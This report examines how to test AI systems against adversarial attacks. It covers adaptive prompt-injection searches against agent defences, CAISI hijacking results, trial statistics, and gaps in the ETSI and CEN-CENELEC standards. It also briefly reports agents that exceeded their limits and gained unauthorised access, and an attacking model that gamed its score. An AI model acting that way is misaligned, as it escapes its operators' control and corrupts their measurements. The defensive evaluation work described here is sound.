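The eighth defence, a model trained to resist injections, went from 5% to 96%.

The standard attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defence. A supplier could therefore add a useless filter to that model, run the standard test and truthfully report that no attack succeeded. The filter with the best result in the Gemini column also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

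These attacks didn't need the resources of a state. On Gemini, half of the successful searches found a text that worked within 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. For the defences outside AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues mainly used a model that learned from its failures, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Across the 29 scenarios that both methods covered, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many participants worked on each scenario and the search ran only once.

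The attacker's knowledge of the defence also mattered. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. With Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full design.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, which plan an agent's actions before reading any outside text, because injections against them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on prompts, filters and training, but not against limiting what an agent may do.

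### NIST's hijacking tests

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap some months earlier, in a much smaller exercise. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports tests of agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was among the best in AgentDojo at resisting injection, and it resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did.

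In each AgentDojo scenario, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters text containing harmful instructions. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

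The 81% success rate is more convincing because CAISI measured it on tasks it had not used to write the attacks. If it had reused the same tasks, the attacks might have worked only because of details in them. Testing on new tasks is also closer to a real attack, since an attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask for. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and a workplace chat.

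CAISI then looked at five harmful tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, since

$$1-0.43^{25}>0.999999.$$

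The real figure was only 80%, so the chance of success must have varied widely between attacks, and some must have failed nearly every time. An average of 57% describes none of the attacks well. CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because a low success rate for stealing files can matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the hospital's assessor makes 300 attempts to mislead the letter-writing model and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%. For $n$ attempts,

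$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is 1% for $n=300$. That looks reassuring until an attacker tries more than once. With 100 independent attempts at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep an attacker's chance below 5% over $k$ attempts, the assessor would need

$$n\ \ge\ k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58k$$

attempts without a success. That is about 5,800 for an attacker who tries 100 times, and about 47,000 for one who uses the 800 queries of the search attack. An automated test could manage this, but people writing letters by hand could not.

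Low attack success rates can mislead. In one of the competition's challenges, against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance of success, a test of 300 attempts would find no successful attack 55% of the time, while an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time.

Three hundred attempts may also provide much less evidence if they are not independent. Suppose the assessor writes 10 malicious letters and puts each into 30 patient records. If each letter works in either every record or none, the assessor has in effect made only 10 trials, and the upper bound on the share of such letters that work is 26% instead of 1%.

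Even 300 independent attacks support a conclusion only about attacks from the same source. Suppose the assessor draws sentences at random from a large collection in which one sentence in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, far below the bound, and the assessor has a 97% chance of drawing no working sentence in 300 attempts. An attacker can search for a working sentence instead of drawing at random, and can use it every time once they find it.

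Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. The learning model that Nasr and colleagues used to attack one defence failed almost completely at first. It then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly turned them into a precise attack. Averaging its early and late attempts would have badly underestimated the risk.

A test report should still give the number of attempts, because 300 failed attempts by a good attacker are better evidence than three. But the assessor should not multiply a 1% bound by the expected number of attacks and report the result as the hospital's risk. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*"

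### A test report for the hospital

A report on the letter-writing system might include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Hashes of the model files, instructions, filters and tool settings |
| Threat model | An outsider gets one letter into a patient's record and wants the draft to leave out a finding |
| Attacker's access | Knows the instructions and the filter's design; no weights; sees the filter's score and the draft after each attempt |
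| Budget | 800 queries per scenario for an automated search; two specialists for ten working days |
| Adaptive attacks | Developed on 40 test records, measured on 60 others |
| Success criterion | A radiologist finds that the planted letter made the draft omit or contradict a finding |
| Results | Success rate for each kind of harm, with the numbers of attempts, separate attacks and records |
| Ordinary use | Share of correct drafts from honest letters, with and without the defence |
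| Re-testing | After a change to the model, instructions, filter, tools or data sources; after a relevant new attack; at least once a year |

The access entry is generous, since a real outsider probably won't see the drafts. But the outsider could still improve an attack step by step by practising on another model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models. The participants broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Some families of attacks also worked on models and scenarios they weren't written for. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An assessor with little time could therefore begin with attacks that worked on a more resistant model.

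The same system can get a different result under a different success criterion. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants scored only if the agent carried out both the attacker's task and the user's. For their main comparison, the researchers counted every attempt that achieved the attacker's task, which gives a higher attack success rate. A hospital should probably use the broader count, since a draft letter that omits a tumour is dangerous even if the rest is correct.

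Automatic scoring needs checking too. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a word many times because this raised its score, although it revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. Software can also mark a successful attack as a failure, so an assessor should read a sample of the recorded failures as well.

Re-testing when a new attack method appears is easy to forget because the hospital's system hasn't changed, but a stronger attack can make the old result obsolete.

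### ETSI's Principle 9 and the draft European tests

EN 304 223 covers testing mainly in Principle 9. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that everything they release has been tested "as part of a security assessment process". Provision 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test the system before deployment, with the developer's support. Both provisions are easy to meet and check, but a supplier could claim to have met 5.2.5-1 after running AgentDojo's standard attack once on GPT-5 Mini and recording a 0% attack success rate.

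The more demanding provisions are recommendations. Developers "should" share their findings with operators (5.2.5-3), and both "should" use independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1). If the supplier doesn't share its findings, the hospital may spend its small budget repeating the supplier's tests.

Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends that developers check whether outputs give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". Someone who plants an instruction in a referral letter is neither an operator nor an end-user, so the provision, read literally, doesn't cover indirect prompt injection, even though ETSI mentions that attack in the standard's introduction. Adding "or third parties" would cover it.

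The headings of clause 11 in prEN 18282 match the report above more closely:

| Item | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282, clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Threat analysis required (5.1.3-1), but not linked to the tests | Heading for identifying relevant adversarial attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | Not specified | Heading, under adversarial testing |
| Query budget | Not specified | No heading |
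| Adaptive attacks | Not specified | No heading; red-team testing could include them |
| Poisoning tests | Not specified | Heading |
| Success criterion | Not specified | Heading for acceptance criteria |
| Re-testing | Recommended after major updates (5.4.1-2) | Heading for life-cycle triggers |
| Independent testers | Recommended (5.2.5-2.1) | No heading |

The heading for the attacker's knowledge applies only to adversarial testing, although poisoning and confidentiality tests need the same information. A membership inference test, for instance, can give quite different results depending on whether the attacker has the weights. CEN-CENELEC also fits the acceptance criteria on one page with four other headings, so they can hardly set a separate limit for every kind of attack.

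CEN-CENELEC aims for "evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. An assessor could reasonably argue that a test without adaptive attacks already fell short of the state of the art well before 2026. It would be better to add one sentence to the part on test design that requires testers to develop at least some attacks for the specific system and to state how much effort they put in.

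wired-gov, a British public-sector news service, described ETSI's assessment guide, TS 104 216, as still in development in January 2026. ETSI refers to it without a date, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. Two suppliers that claim an assessment under TS 104 216 might therefore have followed different texts, so a buyer should write the version number into the contract.

ETSI's rules on changes are also stricter about reviewing threats than about testing. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threats to be reviewed again whenever someone adds or changes a setting. But ETSI only recommends new tests, and only after major updates. Suppose the hospital lets its drafting model search a second archive. The hospital has to consider the new threat, but can leave it untested if it regards the change as minor. A standard should require re-testing whenever a change gives the system a new source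 of outside text or a new action, however small the update.

### Who should test, and with what access?

Nasr and colleagues note that the inventors of a defence are often the best placed to find its weaknesses. However, inventors also have a reason to stop testing when the results look good. In the 2020 study, outsiders found weaknesses that the inventors had missed in all 13 defences. A supplier should therefore try to break its own product first, then give it to testers who gain nothing from a clean result. Outside testing matters even more for the hospital's X-ray classifier, because the hospital both developed it and operates it.

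Independent testers aren't necessarily skilled. Three participants in the competition attempted all 29 scenarios that it shared with the automated search. The best of them succeeded in 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. An assessor can check testers' skill by secretly including an undefended version of the system as a control. If the testers can't break that version, their failure to break the defended one is little evidence that the defence works. Nasr and colleagues paired each defended challenge with an undefended one and did not tell participants which defences might be in place.

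Testers should usually have more access than the expected attacker. They have two weeks, while a real attacker may have a year, and knowing how the filter works makes up for some of the difference. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence. A test with full access also remains useful if the design leaks later.

Suppliers may reasonably refuse to send their weights to a testing company, because that creates another place to steal them from. The testers could instead work on the supplier's premises, or use an interface that returns scores and gradients but not the weights. If they get only the system's final answers, their report should say so. An attack that succeeds with so little access is conclusive evidence that the system is vulnerable, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it would be with full access.

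Public tools reduce the work this testing takes. NIST has a test platform called Dioptra. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* extends AgentDojo and connects it to Inspect, a program for running evaluations. CAISI has added tests for running malicious programs, copying out data in bulk and sending phishing emails. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages the test so that anyone can install it with one command. The hospital's assessor could run it in the morning, replace the simulated office with test patient records, and spend the remaining days on new attacks. A system that fails the packaged test needs no further study until its developer has fixed it. If it passes, the assessor knows only that it resists publicly available attacks, which the developer could also have downloaded.

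## Should a standard fix technical thresholds or processes?

After the hospital receives a test report, someone still has to decide whether the figures are good enough. A standard could set a pass mark that every X-ray classifier must reach, or it could require each provider to assess its own risks and choose measures to match them. A third option is to put ordinary security first, because real attackers mostly use phishing, stolen passwords and other simple methods.

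### The case for a pass mark

A standard could require chest X-ray classifiers to be right on at least 60% of scans when an attacker can change every pixel by up to two grey levels. A hospital could then compare two suppliers on one figure, even without a security specialist. A regulator could refuse a product that scored 55% without arguing about what it means to "withstand" an attack, and suppliers would know when they had done enough.

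The rule would also have to account for sampling error. A classifier whose true accuracy under this attack is 58% will still score 60% or more on about 19% of random test sets of 500 scans. A supplier that could try three separate sets and submit the best result would pass almost half the time. An independent assessor should therefore choose the scans, and the standard could require the lower end of the margin of error to reach 60%, which would take a score of about 64% on 500 scans.

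A pass mark also becomes outdated when attacks improve. If a standard had required a score of 70% against a named attack, one model on the RobustBench leaderboard could have kept its certificate after a stronger attack cut its score to 64%. Requiring a specific defence is even riskier. If a standard had required feature squeezing in 2017, developers would have had to keep installing it after Sharma and Chen beat it in 2018, until the committee revised the standard.

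The right robustness threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate, so a threshold that suits a spam filter could lead a hospital to miss more tumours.

### The case for a risk assessment

A risk assessment can take account of who can reach a system, which varies widely. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, while a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to data, queries, outputs or weights. A single pass mark for resistance to evasion would require the second group to defend against attackers who probably can't reach their models.

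Copying researchers' usual assumptions into a standard would not solve this. Of 11 published query-based evasion attacks that state a number of queries, eight needed between 100 and 1,000, but only 4.8% of the participants allowed a number in that range. Far more allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

The weakness of a risk assessment is that its result depends on who writes it. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked why people considered particular attacks irrelevant. For evasion, 11 participants said an attacker couldn't get at the data, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. Five gave reasons about training data, which is the target of a different attack. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who did were more worried about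 individual attacks.

Two companies with the same product could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both could show an assessor a complete file. If the assessor may only check that the file exists, almost any product can pass. The standard should at least let the assessor reject an analysis that rules out an attack for a bad reason.

### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

The draft European standard prEN 18282 tries to combine technical thresholds with processes. In the scope clause, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution achieves its goal, but Principle 3 allows a justified alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable".

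These two statements are compatible if the criteria apply to the goal and the exception applies only to the method. Suppose the goal is that a crafted scan from a partner clinic rarely leads to a wrong diagnosis in a patient's letter. Adversarial training is one method. If it makes the classifier miss too many rare diseases, the hospital could instead have a radiologist read every clinic scan before seeing the classifier's answer. An assessor could test both methods the same way, by submitting crafted scans and counting the letters with a wrong diagnosis.

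The conflict arises when no available method meets the goal. Principle 3 requires the provider to justify the alternative, but doesn't require the alternative to meet the same criterion. A provider might argue that adversarial training is infeasible, add a weak input filter instead, and explain the choice at length.

It is also unclear for whom a technique has to be attainable. CEN-CENELEC justify the exception on the grounds that techniques are not equally mature or available for all types of system and contexts. This suggests that the exception covers gaps in the technology rather than small company budgets, but a provider could read "contexts" more broadly. A better version would require the provider to test the alternative against the original criterion and report any shortfall to the buyer.

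### What real attackers do

A pass mark or risk assessment has little value if it directs money away from more likely attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients and found none.

They also did the study of cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST's taxonomy cites. According to their conference slides, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 (the taxonomy gives 4,600). The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In the small subset the researchers examined more closely, attackers had used techniques known for decades.

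A model is also usually only one part of a larger defence. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. Few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The filter also takes time to reach a verdict, so an attacker can't easily tell which change worked.

The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attack's cost. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. A criminal who pays for working time might prefer the third-place team's method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted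 people's time.

The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Although 17.3% of participants had seen someone get around an AI system, only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Two of the five cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which may not have been caused deliberately. In another, people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A hospital that pays a contractor to label data should probably worry more about this than about gradient-based attacks. Other participants reported ordinary attacks, such as criminals using their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

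However, this evidence could easily miss successful attacks. The phishing study looked at pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any attack that left the detector confident in the wrong answer. If a crafted X-ray fooled the hospital's classifier, the error would look like any other and might never reach a database. Apruzzese and colleagues refer in their abstract to "abundant real-world evidence" of simple tactics, but in their slides they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

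Tests that use gradients can be useful even if no attacker ever runs one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. A tester with gradients can find many of the same weaknesses faster. Whether to add a defence is a separate question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit for systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the weights and the systems aren't built to answer their queries.

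### Attacks on models since 2025

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, still find relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in operation. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, but they cite papers from 2023 and 2024 for this claim, so it is not new evidence about 2026.

They list several vulnerabilities in AI agents that have entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, including EchoLeak from 2025 and ShareLeak and Reprompt from 2026. Such an entry shows that a product had a weakness, not that an attacker used it to harm anyone. They also mention recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The agents were the intruders in these cases, so the incidents don't show how often outsiders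 attack models.

The copying campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 are better evidence of harm to model owners, although both companies were reporting harm to themselves. The campaigns support part of the case for ordinary security, because the copiers used large numbers of accounts rather than mathematical attacks. But protecting the weights file would not have stopped the copying.

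Ordinary security should therefore come first in the budget, but a standard has to cover more than that. Several of the most useful protections for AI are ordinary controls applied in new places, such as limits on what a letter-writing model may open or checks on who is behind a group of accounts. prEN 18282 is not enough by itself either, because it leaves out the conventional security that would stop the more likely attacks.

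### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that restrict a model. According to NIST, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, which supports changing AI rules after release instead of relying on one approval. If that is right, no standard could soundly certify a chatbot as permanently secure.

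The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some set of prompts. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. A checker $C(T,p)$ returns 1 only if $p$ is a valid proof of the true statement $T$. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement $T$ with

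$$C(T,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every }p.$$

The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the prompt $x$, and consider the statement

$$K(x)>n.$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs a fixed number of bits $c$, plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. Because of this contradiction,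 the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt once $n$ is large enough.

Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of a program, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past the filter. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof.

The theorem doesn't prove Vassilev's conclusion. It applies even to a filter that blocks everything, because the set of blocked prompts is infinite. There are facts about program lengths that this filter's checker can't prove, yet no prompt gets through. A more realistic example is an appointment system that accepts 20 fixed requests and rejects all other text. To prove the conclusion, Vassilev would need to define harmful prompts independently of what the filter blocks, and show that no filter can stop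 all of them while letting useful requests through.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The set of prompts is then finite, so for a large enough $n$ the statement $K(x)>n$ is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker never proves the statement, but a checker that fails to prove a false statement is working properly. The preprint makes a sounder practical point, which is that nobody could test every prompt that fits in a modern model, and people can express the same request in endless ways.

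### One approval or continuous updates?

Even if some prompt always got through, the theorem would apply to the filter both before and after each update, so it can't show that updating helps. The recommendations in the announcement have a separate, economic basis. They aim to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. NIST advises organisations to have red teams search constantly for new attacks, to update their guardrails against them, and to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

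The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues are good experimental support for this advice. But many of the attacks needed fewer than 50 queries, which suggests that the economic goal is far from being met.

Monitoring can't replace approval where the hospital wouldn't notice an attack or couldn't repair the damage:

| Event | Would the hospital notice? | Could an update repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
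| A planted letter makes the model request a forbidden record | Yes, if the software logs refused requests | There is little to repair, because the software refused |
| A planted letter makes a draft omit a tumour | Only if a doctor compares the draft with the record | It protects later patients, but not one whose treatment was delayed |
| Someone triggers a backdoor in the classifier | Perhaps not, because it looks like an ordinary mistake | No, the hospital has to replace or retrain the model |
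| Someone copies the weights | Perhaps, from an alarm on outgoing data | No |

A standard should therefore require tests both before and after release. ETSI's EN 304 223 has elements of both, but its duties after release are weaker. Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends that developers and operators continuously monitor and review their infrastructure according to their risk appetite, so an operator willing to accept more risk could review it rarely. Principle 12, on monitoring a system's behaviour, requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. The standard also only recommends new tests after major updates, so an operator could test once, never analyse its logs and still conform.

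Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory, because the logs may be gone by the time someone needs them. The Act's logging rules also don't require separate entries for tool calls or memory changes, so an investigator might know that an agent sent a message but not which document led it to do so.

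Processes can have thresholds too. A standard could require an operator to review alarms within one working day, test its system against a relevant new attack within 30 days, and be able to switch off a compromised tool within an hour. An assessor can use records and a drill to check whether the operator meets these limits. Meeting them would take more than a well-written policy, but it wouldn't show how well the model resists attack.

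### What small developers can manage

These duties are hardest on small companies, which are common in AI. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 34% of the participants worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. A company with five employees has about 1,100 working days a year. The test of the hospital's letter-writing system included 20 days of work by two specialists, ten days each. Repeating that work once a year would take less than 2% of the company's working time, while repeating it every month would take 22%.

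The company could instead run an automated set of attacks after each monthly update and save the specialists for a yearly test and for riskier changes. A pass mark would help with the monthly tests, since the company could download a packaged test and know what result it needs. A risk assessment requires someone who understands the attacks, so a small company may have to hire a consultant, who could easily spend more time writing the assessment than working on the system.

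Exempting small companies altogether would be hard to justify. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between an organisation's size and its exposure to attacks, although few participants had been exposed, so the survey could have missed a modest link. A five-person company can also sell a classifier to 50 hospitals. The amount of testing should depend mainly on the harm a failure could cause, so the same company could use only a free attack suite to test a tool that sorts holiday photographs.
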